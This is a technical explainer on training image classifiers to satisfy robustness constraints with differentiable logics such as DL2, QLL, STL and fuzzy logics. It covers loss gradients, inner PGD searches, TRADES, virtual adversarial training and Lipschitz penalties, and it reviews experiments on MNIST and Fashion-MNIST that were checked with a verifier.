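A signed loss uses a − b without the cut-off. It is zero at the boundary and negative when the constraint holds with room to spare, and the size of the negative value is the margin. Two of the logics in the 2026 experiments use signed losses. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed one of them, STL, for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for describing signals over time. The other, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), is the paper's own proposal. For SCR, both give the loss η − z_c, which has a slope of −1 along the true class's logit everywhere.

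A loss whose slope never becomes zero works better for the search than for the weight update. Once a network satisfies the constraint throughout the ball, a hinge loss no longer changes the weights, but η − z_c keeps pushing the true class's logit up. The easiest way to lower η − z_c is then to add the same amount to all ten logits, which changes neither the prediction loss nor the predicted class.

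### Dividing the gradient among rivals

With ten classes, CR is a conjunction of nine comparisons, and the way a logic combines them determines which rivals the training step pushes down. QLL uses a smoothed maximum. If the individual losses are a₁, …, aₙ, their conjunction is

(1/k) · log( exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·aₙ) )

The constant k, called hardness, controls how closely this expression approximates the largest loss. The slope with respect to each loss is that loss's share of the sum inside the logarithm, so the slopes are all positive and add up to 1.

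The formula for CR in the 2026 paper also compares the true class with itself. This looks pointless, since z_c − z_c is always zero, but it changes the loss considerably:

QLL loss for CR = (1/k) · log( sum over all classes i, including c, of exp(k·(z_i − z_c)) )

For k = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy. For any other k, it is the cross-entropy computed on k times the logits, then divided by k. The extra zero keeps QLL's loss for CR positive, whereas its loss for SCR can turn negative. The weight update therefore can't lower the CR loss without limit by inflating the logits. As k grows, the loss approaches max(0, −margin), which is the hinge with its flat region. At k = 5, the value used for CR in the experiments, the loss exceeds that hinge by at most 0.46 for ten classes.

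The slopes below are with respect to the logits of a four-class network, where the true class has logit 3 and the other classes have logits 4, 3.5 and 0.

| Loss | True class (3) | Rival at 4 | Rival at 3.5 | Rival at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative margin | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| QLL, k = 1 (cross-entropy) | −0.82 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| QLL, k = 5 | −0.99 | 0.92 | 0.08 | almost 0 |

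The margin loss gives no gradient to the wrong class that scores 3.5, although that class also scores higher than the true class. DL2 gives equal gradients to both wrong classes that outscore the true class, however far ahead they are. QLL gives the largest gradient to the highest-scoring wrong class and smaller gradients to the rest.

The slope can be very close to 0. For logits (5, 2, 1), where CR holds, the slope along the runner-up is about 0.05 at k = 1 and 0.0000003 at k = 5. PGD can still use its sign. For the weight update, the 2026 experiments rescale the constraint's gradient, which compensates for a tiny slope but not for a slope of zero.

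Fuzzy logics, which assign each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, have more trouble. Their comparisons count as completely true as soon as z_i ≤ z_c, so they're flat in the same place as the hinge. Their conjunctions add problems of their own:

- Gödel logic takes the minimum, so only the worst comparison has a slope.
- Łukasiewicz logic adds the truth values of two statements, subtracts 1 and cuts the result off at 0. If nine comparisons are each true to degree 0.85, the total is 7.65 − 8 = −0.35, which becomes 0, and the slope vanishes although each comparison is nearly true.
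- Product logic multiplies, so the slope along one comparison is the product of the other eight. If each is true to degree 0.5, that is about 0.004.

A conjunction has a property called shadow-lifting if it improves whenever any one of its parts improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on two numbers can have this property, be associative (so that grouping doesn't matter) and also give a for "a and a". DL2 and QLL lack the last of these properties. In QLL with k = 5, "a and a" is 0.14 higher than a. STL is not associative, and according to Flinkow and colleagues its gradients differ noticeably from those of a true maximum.

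### The 2026 experiments

Flinkow and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with each of these logics and then tried to verify them. All networks had the same architecture and were trained for 100 passes through the data. Every inner search used AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 20 steps and two restarts. The baseline networks had ordinary training, without a constraint or an attack. The verifier Marabou had 30 seconds to prove the property or find a counterexample for each image in a fixed random subset of the test images.

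The percentages below are averages over five random seeds. For SCR, the true class's logit had to be at least 0.7. The "own attack" uses the same loss as training, and the "QLL attack" uses QLL's loss on every network.

| Property | Training | Prediction accuracy | Random samples | Own attack | QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, ε = 0.1 | Baseline | 97.6 | 99.9 | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
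| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| CR, ε = 0.2 | Baseline | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
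| | Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

(Yager logic is another fuzzy logic, with a conjunction that approximates the minimum.)

The SCR rows nearly isolate the effect of the flat region. SCR has only one comparison and therefore no conjunctions, and its loss is η − z_c for STL and QLL and max(0, η − z_c) for DL2. Removing the cut-off at zero raised the share of images verified from 24.2% to 93.4%. Marabou timed out on the rest, so it found no counterexample for any image. Prediction accuracy hardly changed.

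However, the 93.4% is weak evidence of stable classification, because raising all the logits by the same amount would have been enough to pass the threshold. The paper doesn't report whether they also satisfy CR.

CR is much harder to train for, partly because shifting the logits doesn't help and partly because the radius is twice as large. QLL is the only logic with a substantial verified share, at 46.0%, and it lowers prediction accuracy by 1.5 points. Its verified share varied widely across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. For DL2, the standard deviation of 21.6 is twice the mean of 10.4, which with five runs is possible only if one network reached about 49% and the other four were near zero. DL2 can therefore roughly match QLL's average, but it usually doesn't. At half the training radius, Marabou proved CR for 88.2% of images with QLL and 38.6% with DL2.

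STL's loss also has a slope both where the constraint holds and where it is violated, yet its verified share for CR is zero. A slope where the constraint holds is evidently not enough, and the conjunction seems to matter too. Flinkow and colleagues suspect that STL's gradients are the cause, but say their experiments can't separate the effect of the range of values from that of the conjunction.

A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with standard adversarial training. QLL's loss for CR is a rescaled cross-entropy, so the natural baseline is a network trained on plain cross-entropy at the worst input. Without that baseline, the table shows that QLL beats the other logics, but not that training for CR requires a logic.

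The ranking is similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes. Marabou proved SCR for 99.0% of images when the network was trained with STL or QLL, and for 15.2% with DL2. The paper gives the radius for this SCR result as 0.2 in one place and 0.1 in another. For CR at ε = 0.2, Marabou verified 23.2% of images with QLL and none with DL2 or STL.

The same dataset was also used to test a weaker version of CR at ε = 0.1. This version allows the prediction to change from shirt to coat but not from shirt to shoe, so the true class only has to score higher than the classes in the opposite group. The verified share with QLL was between 87.2% and 97.4%, depending on the hardness, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for STL. The QLL share was highest at k = 1, but among the other settings the results varied about as much between seeds as between settings.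 Prediction accuracy fell from 87.4% to about 85%.

### Attacks that reuse the training loss

For the four fuzzy logics, the attack that used the training loss found no violation of CR around 92.3% to 94.7% of the test images. Marabou proved the property for none of the images it examined and found counterexamples for at least 99.5% of them, leaving the rest undecided. The QLL attack had already found violations around more than 99% of these images.

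The attack failed for the same reason as the training. The fuzzy loss is flat at a correctly classified image, so neither the attack nor the search during training had a gradient to follow there. The column for random samples supports this explanation. Under random disturbances, the same networks obeyed CR in 94.6% to 95.3% of cases, so the attack found only about one or two percentage points more violations than random sampling.

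An attack can thus miss the same violations as the training loss, and a network that learned nothing about the constraint can then look as if it had learned it almost perfectly. In the dice experiments with the constraint against opposite faces, the networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic have the same prediction accuracy and verified share as the baseline, down to the decimals of the standard deviations. The constraint loss appears to have left their weights unchanged, yet their own attacks gave them scores of 95.0% and 97.4%.

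Flinkow and colleagues avoided this distortion by attacking every network with QLL, a loss that has a slope everywhere, but such an attack can still miss counterexamples. Another dice constraint requires the network to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. For networks trained with QLL, the QLL attack found counterexamples for 48.5% of images. Marabou found them for 79.4%, proved the constraint for 14.7% and left 5.9% undecided.

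## How is a network trained to bound the change in its output?

Output-distance robustness (SR) requires the output to stay within δ of f(x̂), the output at the anchor. The inner search therefore maximises ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ over inputs x in the ε-ball. It needs no label because the reference is the network's own output.

The search also doesn't distinguish between increases and decreases in the true class's probability. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 at the anchor, 0.45 at one input in the ball and 0.95 at another. A search for the highest cross-entropy selects the input with 0.45, which the network misclassifies. A search for the largest output distance selects the input with 0.95, because the probability there differs from the anchor's by 0.35, compared with 0.15 at the other input. The weight update then makes the network less confident at an input it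 already classifies correctly.

### The search has no slope at the anchor

The obvious place to start is the anchor, but there the search gets stuck. Take a network with one input and one score, f(x) = 3x, and write t for x − x̂. The squared output distance is 9t², with slope 18t, which is zero at the anchor. The plain distance is 3|t|. Its slope is 3 on one side and −3 on the other, and at the anchor it has none. (PyTorch, the software library behind many of these experiments, returns zero at that point.)

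The same thing happens in any network. For the squared distance,

∇ₓ ½‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖² = J(x)ᵀ (f(x) − f(x̂))

where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. At the anchor the bracket is zero, so the gradient is too. For the plain Euclidean distance one has to divide this gradient by ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖, which gives 0/0. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q lies from another set p:

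KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two sets are equal and positive otherwise, so its minimum is at the anchor, where its gradient is zero.

Casadio and colleagues describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as starting at the anchor. This works for cross-entropy against the label, which normally has a nonzero gradient there, but a search for output distance would never move because its gradient at the anchor is zero.

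DL2's hinge makes this problem worse because it stays flat until the output has moved by δ. Fischer and colleagues search on the negated constraint, minimizing max(0, δ − ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖). This function can have a nonzero gradient as soon as the search leaves the anchor, but something else still has to move the search off the anchor.

### Random starts and small nudges

The simplest remedy is to start PGD at a random point in the permitted region, as *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) does. Almost any such point works with a squared distance or KL divergence, but with the hinge the starting point must already violate SR. In the 2025 experiment described below, around 14% of random samples did so for the ordinarily trained MNIST network, so 30 restarts gave the search a fair chance of starting from a violation. After DL2 training only about 2% did,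 so the search has the fewest useful starting points when the remaining violations are hardest to find.

A much smaller nudge is enough for a loss without a flat region. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced a training method called TRADES. Its search adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each pixel before running PGD, which they say is because the gradient is zero at the anchor. In the toy network, the slope of the squared distance at t = 0.001 is only 0.018, but that is enough because PGD uses only the slope's sign. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the step size was 0.007, so the first step was seven times the standard deviation of the noise.

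The search can also use a different loss from the one that trains the weights. Adversarial logit pairing, which Zhang and colleagues compare with TRADES, uses the label to find an input with high cross-entropy, then penalises the distance between its logits and the anchor's. This gives the search a nonzero gradient from the start. However, the search looks for inputs that lower the true class's probability, so it would miss the rise from 0.6 to 0.95 in the example above.

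### Using the curvature instead

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, trained networks to keep their output probabilities stable in the direction that changes them most, which they found without labels. A later paper, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, derives the search in detail. Write r for x − x̂ and D(r) for the KL divergence between the probabilities at x̂ and at x̂ + r. Both D and its gradient are zero at r = 0, so close to the anchor only the curvature distinguishes one direction from another:

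D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀ H r

H is the matrix of second derivatives at the anchor. Among all disturbances of Euclidean length ε, the right-hand side is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction of greatest curvature. For an MNIST image H has more than 600,000 entries, so the method avoids computing it:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at the point ξd, with ξ = 0.000001. Since the gradient at zero vanishes, the result is roughly ξ · Hd.
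3. Rescale the result to length 1. Multiplying by H stretches d most along the direction of greatest curvature, so repeating steps 2 and 3 brings d closer and closer to it.
4. Move a distance ε from the anchor in that direction.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the network's outputs are 3x₁ and x₂, and D is the squared distance between outputs instead of the KL divergence. Then D(r) = 9r₁² + r₂², and the worst direction is (1, 0). At a randomly drawn direction of (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of D is proportional to (10.8, 1.6), which rescales to about (0.99, 0.15). At ε = 0.1, the random direction gives 43% of the largest possible D, and the direction found after one round of the method gives 98%.

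Miyato and colleagues also found no substantial gain from using more than one round on real data. Virtual adversarial training took at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. TRADES starts in nearly the same way, because the gradient after a tiny random nudge r is roughly Hr. It then recomputes the gradient at each step, whereas virtual adversarial training relies on the curvature at the anchor, which may be misleading if the network bends sharply further out.

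Searching for the worst direction, as virtual adversarial training does, lowered test error on MNIST more than random disturbances did. With all 60,000 labels available and the settings tuned separately for each method, the test error was 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% with random disturbances and 0.64% with virtual adversarial training. When only 100 images had labels, and the networks learned stability from the unlabelled ones too, the error was 6.81% with random disturbances and 1.36% with virtual adversarial training. These are errors on undisturbed images, so they show that the search helps a network generalise but don't measure SR.

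### TRADES as an output-distance loss

TRADES adds a stability term to the prediction loss:

total loss = cross-entropy at x̂ + (1/λ) · largest divergence between the outputs at x̂ and at any x in the ball

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the divergence as the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. TRADES has no δ, so it penalises every change in the output, however small. A small enough KL divergence still guarantees SR, because by Pinsker's inequality no single probability can differ by more than √(KL/2). For example, if the KL divergence stays below 0.005 throughout the ball, SR holds on probabilities with δ = 0.05.

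Conversely, satisfying SR doesn't keep the KL divergence small. If a class's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.00001 and the only other class takes up the difference, neither probability changes by more than 0.01, but the KL divergence is about 0.06. The KL divergence increases sharply when an unlikely class becomes much less likely, even though this hardly affects the largest change in any probability.

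The TRADES algorithm targets output distance more directly than the theory behind it does. Zhang and colleagues start with two classes and a single score whose sign decides the class. They divide the error under attack into inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack and inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. To reduce the second group, they penalise small or negative values of f(x) · f(x̂), the product of the scores for the original and attacked inputs. This product is largest when both scores have the same sign and are large in magnitude, even if they are far apart, so the penalty encourages a stable class. It became an output-distance loss when they extended it to several classes by comparing whole sets of probabilities.

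### Two outputs move in one update

Once the search has found x, training holds it fixed and changes the weights θ. The loss contains the network twice, at x and at the anchor, so its gradient has two parts:

∇_θ ½‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖² = (J_θ(x) − J_θ(x̂))ᵀ (f(x) − f(x̂))

J_θ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The term with J_θ(x) moves the output at x towards the anchor's output, and the term with J_θ(x̂) moves the anchor's output towards the output at x. The gradient of the plain distance is this gradient divided by ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖. The hinge has the same gradient as the plain distance when the distance exceeds δ, and zero gradient otherwise.

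Some methods hold the anchor's output fixed, which removes the part with J_θ(x̂), and others put the label in its place. Take f(x) = wx + b with w = 3 and b = 0, an anchor at 0.5 and a disturbed input at 0.6. The outputs are 1.5 and 1.8, a distance of 0.3. One descent step on half the squared distance, with learning rate 0.1, gives:

| Reference for the output at x | New w | New b | Output at anchor | Output at x | Distance |
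|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's output, free to move | 2.997 | 0 | 1.4985 | 1.7982 | 0.2997 |
| Anchor's output, held fixed | 2.982 | −0.03 | 1.4610 | 1.7592 | 0.2982 |
| A label of 2 | 3.012 | 0.02 | 1.5260 | 1.8272 | 0.3012 |

When both outputs can move, the effects on b cancel and only the slope w changes. If the anchor's output is treated as fixed, the step lowers the output at x by 0.041 but also lowers the anchor's actual output by 0.039, so most of the correction merely shifts the whole function. If the reference is instead a label of 2, the step increases the distance between the two outputs, because the output at x was already closer to the label than the anchor's output was. Casadio and colleagues recommend using the network's current output as the reference because a constraint loss that uses the label also rewards accuracy, so its weight no longer controls robustness alone.

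The published methods differ in whether they treat the anchor's output as a constant when updating the weights. TRADES and the code that Flinkow presents update the weights through both outputs. Virtual adversarial training computes the anchor's probabilities with the current weights and then treats them as constants. In the code of Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, the TRADES search also fixes the anchor's output, but this makes no difference because only x changes during a search. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* takes the reference for unlabelled images from a separate network trained in the ordinary way. That reference can't change during training, but the new network also learns the other network's mistakes.

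The KL divergence corrects the two outputs unevenly, even if both can move. Suppose the anchor's probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.0001 and those at x are 0.5 and 0.5. The slope of the divergence with respect to the first logit has size about 0.5 at x and 0.0009 at the anchor. Almost all of the direct correction therefore goes to the output at x rather than to the confident output at the anchor. The squared distance between logits has slopes of equal size at both points.

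### The pull towards a constant output

If training can change both outputs, shrinking all the logits always reduces the distance between them. But with the anchor's output held fixed, shrinking the logits at x can increase the distance. For example, when those logits are a scaled-down version of the anchor's, the update enlarges them. Fixing the anchor's output therefore weakens the incentive to shrink the logits, although a constant network still has zero constraint loss.

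The prediction loss pulls the other way, and the weight decides where the two balance. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 3 at the anchor and its logits move by at most 1 within the ball. If training can only multiply all logits by a factor s, and w is the weight on the plain output distance, the total loss is

log(1 + exp(−3s)) + w · s

For w below 1.5, the best s gives the true class a probability of 1 − w/3, which is 0.93 for w = 0.2 and 0.67 for w = 1. For w of 1.5 or more, the best s is zero, and the network gives the same output for every input.

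An allowance δ stops the shrinking. With the hinge and δ = 0.5, the constraint loss becomes w · max(0, s − 0.5), which is flat once s falls to 0.5. The true class then keeps a probability of 0.82 however large w is. The flat region hampers the search, but it is useful here because only the prediction loss affects training on images where SR already holds.

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) object to the hard limit itself, because two nearly identical networks can receive opposite verdicts if one's output change is just within δ and the other's is just beyond it. They also see little use in DL2's guarantee about a loss of exactly zero, since in practice the loss never reaches zero. (The hinge loss can reach zero for a single image, but hardly ever does for the whole training set.) They prove that, for formulas without quantifiers in their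 own logic, the loss corresponds to a degree of satisfaction equal to exp(−loss).

If that logic translates the SR comparison into ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ, as it does for other comparisons, the verdict changes gradually: with δ = 0.05, a distance of 0.049 has degree 1.001 and a distance of 0.051 has degree 0.999. But δ is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient, and training minimises the output distance even when it is already below δ, much as TRADES does. In the example above, the network would become constant again for w ≥ 1.5.

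Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on undisturbed inputs, but an attack can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the constant classifier as the stability term's weight, 1/λ, grows without limit, and towards the striped one as the weight falls to zero.

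On real images the effect was milder. They trained networks with ε = 0.1 on MNIST and ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, and measured how often the predicted class was right, with and without a PGD attack:

| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 99.24% | 95.57% | 83.82% | 49.67% |
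| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 raised accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised accuracy under attack by 1 point and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2. None of these networks came close to being constant, but these figures only record the class, so it isn't clear from them how far the probabilities moved within the ball.

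### Distances between logits and between probabilities

The same δ allows very different behaviour depending on whether it limits the change in the logits or in the probabilities. In a two-class network, a fall in the margin from 0.2 to 0 lowers the true class's probability from 0.55 to 0.50, which is almost all of the change that δ = 0.05 allows. A fall in the margin from 20 to 5 lowers the probability by less than 0.01, although at least one logit must move by 7.5 or more.

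A network can therefore meet a limit on probabilities by making its logits very large. If one class's logit exceeds every other by at least 5.14 throughout the ball, a ten-class network gives that class a probability of at least 0.95. No probability can change by more than 0.05, so SR holds with δ = 0.05 however much the logits change. Minimising cross-entropy favours large margins, which makes SR harder to satisfy on logits but easier on probabilities, as long as the correct class has the largest logit throughout the ball. If the predicted class changes somewhere in the ball, larger logits make the violation worse.

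The formula in the 2025 paper by Flinkow and colleagues doesn't specify the kind of output, but the code in Flinkow's 2025 slides applies softmax to both outputs, subtracts them and takes the largest change in any class. An earlier version in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, 2024) does the same. The example network on the package's PyPI page, *Property-Driven Machine Learning*, ends in a linear layer, so it passes logits to the constraint and softmax is applied only once. The experiment's δ = 0.05 therefore means five percentage points of probability and isn't comparable with the δ = 10 that Casadio and colleagues used on clamped logits.

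### The 2025 experiment on MNIST

Flinkow and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. Training ran for 100 passes through the data.

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Constraint accuracy (random samples) | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security (attack) | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

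Training with DL2 raised constraint security from almost nothing to 92.38%, but it also increased the share of misclassified images from 0.7% to 3.0%. Networks trained with fuzzy logic reached nearly the same security but misclassified 13.7% of images. The paper gives one result for all fuzzy logics, presumably because they differ in how they combine statements and SR is a single comparison. Flatter, less confident outputs would explain both the high constraint accuracy and the additional misclassifications, but the paper doesn't report how confident the networks were.

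GradNorm, the loss-balancing algorithm, adjusted the loss weights throughout training in all these runs, so the accuracy gap between DL2 and fuzzy logic may partly reflect the weights it settled on. For each network, the paper reports whichever of the last ten epochs had the highest product of the three percentages on the test set, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new images. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary across random seeds.

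The attack results also need checking against a verifier. *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025), a conference poster, does this for MNIST networks trained for SR with ε = 0.4 and an unstated δ. With DL2, constraint security was 100%, but the verifier proved SR for 384 of 500 sampled test images at ε = 0.2, 183 at ε = 0.3 and 73 at ε = 0.4. The poster reports these results as 92.98%, 55.29% and 20.51% because it divides the counts by 413, 331 and 356 rather than by 500, apparently leaving out images that the verifier couldn't decide.

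If so, the verifier found violations around 283 images at ε = 0.4, although the attack had found none. The baseline results also suggest a weak attack. Baseline constraint security was 79.68%, yet the verifier proved SR for none of the 500 images at ε = 0.3 or 0.4, apparently without leaving any case undecided. An attack that gets stuck near the anchor or on the flat part of a hinge would produce this gap, though the poster doesn't identify the cause. Fuzzy logic also did better here than in the MNIST table above, with 94.87% prediction accuracy against 93.07% for DL2, but the verifier proved SR at ε = 0.4 for only 27 images.

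## How is a network trained to bound output change relative to input change?

Lipschitz robustness (LR) allows the output to change by at most L times the distance between the input x and the anchor x̂. An inner search for violations can maximise either of two quantities:

- the difference, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · ‖x − x̂‖
- the ratio, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ / ‖x − x̂‖

LR fails at x when the difference is positive, which happens exactly when the ratio is above L. But the violation with the largest ratio may not have the largest difference, because the difference equals the input distance multiplied by (ratio − L). With L = 10, a ratio of 12 at distance 0.1 gives a difference of 0.2, while a ratio of 50 at distance 0.002 gives a difference of 0.08.

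For Lipschitz robustness, DL2's loss is the amount by which the output change exceeds L times the input change, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The 2025 code by Flinkow and colleagues also compares these two quantities, so with DL2 it trains on the same difference.

### A violation close to the anchor

Take a network with one input and one score. As the input moves away from the anchor, the score rises by 0.1 over the first 0.002 and then stays flat. Let L = 10 and ε = 0.1.

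| Distance from the anchor | Output change | Change that LR allows | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

LR fails at every distance between 0 and 0.01 and holds from there to the edge of the ball. Output-distance robustness (SR) holds easily with δ = 1, the limit LR sets at the edge.

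A search that starts at the anchor and moves 0.01 per step checks the distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and finds no violation at any of them. A search that ends at the edge also finds none. Projected gradient descent (PGD) often ends at the edge because, on a nearly linear function, the output change keeps growing until the projection stops the search.

With images, random starting points hardly help PGD test inputs close to the anchor. If each of 784 pixels is drawn uniformly from within 0.1 of its anchor value, and distance is the largest change in any pixel, then 99.96% of starting points lie more than 0.099 from the anchor. To test closer inputs, PGD has to start from points drawn at a small distance that is set first.

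A search that has moved too far from the anchor can return only if its objective still has a nonzero gradient. Beyond a distance of 0.01, the hinge is constant at zero, so it has no gradient to follow. Without the cut-off at zero, the difference falls by 10 per unit of distance, so its gradient leads back towards the anchor. The ratio, which is 0.1/t at distance t, also rises towards the anchor, and does so increasingly steeply.

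If the score keeps rising after the ramp with a slope of 12, the difference grows from 0.08 at the end of the ramp to 0.276 at the edge, while the ratio falls from 50 to about 12.8. The difference search therefore moves outwards and the ratio search moves inwards. Both find a violation, but training then corrects the network in different places.

A ratio search with steps of 0.01 can still jump over the ramp, so the steps have to shrink near the anchor. The search also needs a minimum distance from the anchor, because the ratio is 0/0 at the anchor itself and rounding errors dominate it very close by. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so at a distance of 0.000001 rounding alone can add 1 to the ratio.

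How close two inputs or outputs are also depends on how distance is measured. The code by Flinkow and colleagues uses Euclidean distance for both. A PGD step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.01 covers a distance of 0.28. At a corner of the ball with ε = 0.1, the distance is 2.8, so L = 10 allows the output to change by 28. If input distance were the largest change in any pixel, it would be 0.1 at that corner, and the output could change by only 1.

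### The weight update is the same as for SR

For a fixed x, the hinges for SR and LR subtract different allowances, δ and L · ‖x − x̂‖, but neither allowance depends on the weights θ. When both hinges are positive, their gradients are identical:

∇_θ (‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ) = ∇_θ (‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L · ‖x − x̂‖) = ∇_θ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖

Training for SR and training for LR therefore differ only in the x found by the search and in when the penalty reaches zero. Take f(x) = wx + b with w = 3, an anchor at 0.5, δ = 0.1 and L = 2. At x = 0.6 the output change is 0.3, and both hinges are positive with slope 0.1 with respect to w. At this x, the SR penalty reaches zero when w falls to 1, and the LR penalty when w falls to 2. At x = 0.51, with w still at 3, the output change is 0.03. SR allows this change, but LR penalises it because its limit there is 0.02.

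If δ = Lε and the search always ends at distance ε, even these differences disappear, because the two allowances are equal at every x used in training. LR training is then the same as SR training.

The difference also gives close-range violations little influence on the weights. The function above is equally steep everywhere, yet the slope of the LR hinge with respect to w is ten times smaller at x = 0.51 than at x = 0.6. The ratio hinge, max(0, ratio − L), is the difference hinge divided by the distance, and its gradient is larger by the same factor:

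| Loss | Slope along w at x = 0.6 | Slope along w at x = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| SR hinge, δ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| LR difference hinge, L = 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| LR ratio hinge, L = 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the ramp example, dividing by the distance multiplies the gradient by 500 at the end of the ramp, but only by 10 for a violation at the edge of the ball. This restores the weight of steep spots near the anchor, but a few very close pairs can then dominate the update for a whole batch.

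### Where ratio search comes from

Ratio search began in image generation. A generative adversarial network trains an image generator against a second network that compares its images with real ones. In the Wasserstein version, the theory requires this second network, the critic, to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 over all inputs. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) trained critics with the square of the ratio hinge, evaluated at inputs chosen by an inner search. Other researchers had already tried the ratio penalty on random pairs, but it worked only on toy datasets. Terjék's explanation is that a random pair usually violates the constraint by far less than the maximum.

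The search uses the repeated-gradient method of virtual adversarial training to find the direction in which the output changes most. It then draws the distance at random, between 0.1 and 10 for CIFAR-10, so that the penalty applies at several scales. Terjék acknowledges that this finds the highest ratio only if the ratio doesn't vary with distance along the chosen direction. In the ramp example, one in ten distances drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1 would expose the violation, compared with two in three drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.1.

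If the distance between the inputs is fixed, the denominator of the ratio is constant, so maximising the ratio means finding the largest output change. Terjék derives virtual adversarial training this way, as Lipschitz regularisation with L = 0. The derivation assumes that a true distance replaces the KL divergence and that the largest ratio occurs at the full search distance.

The ratio penalty targeted a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the norm of the critic's gradient settled at about 5. On CIFAR-10, the ratio penalty still produced images closer to real ones than a gradient-norm penalty did in the same code, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 12.96 against 15.42. On large images of faces, it did worse than the original gradient penalty, with a distance of 14.65 against 8.69.

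Terjék also found that critics trained best when the weight update could change both outputs, whereas holding the anchor's output fixed was important for classifying images with few labels.

In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) search over the distance as well as the direction. They keep a set of image pairs and, before every weight update, move both images in each pair a small step in the direction that raises the ratio. The pairs carry over from one batch to the next, so the steps add up to a long search while each takes little computation. The training loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the highest ratio in the set.

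This penalty has no anchor, ball or target L. It never switches off, so its strength has to be controlled through λ. The algorithm raises λ while training accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it otherwise. Bungert and colleagues prove that if the trained networks converge as λ grows without limit, they converge to a constant function.

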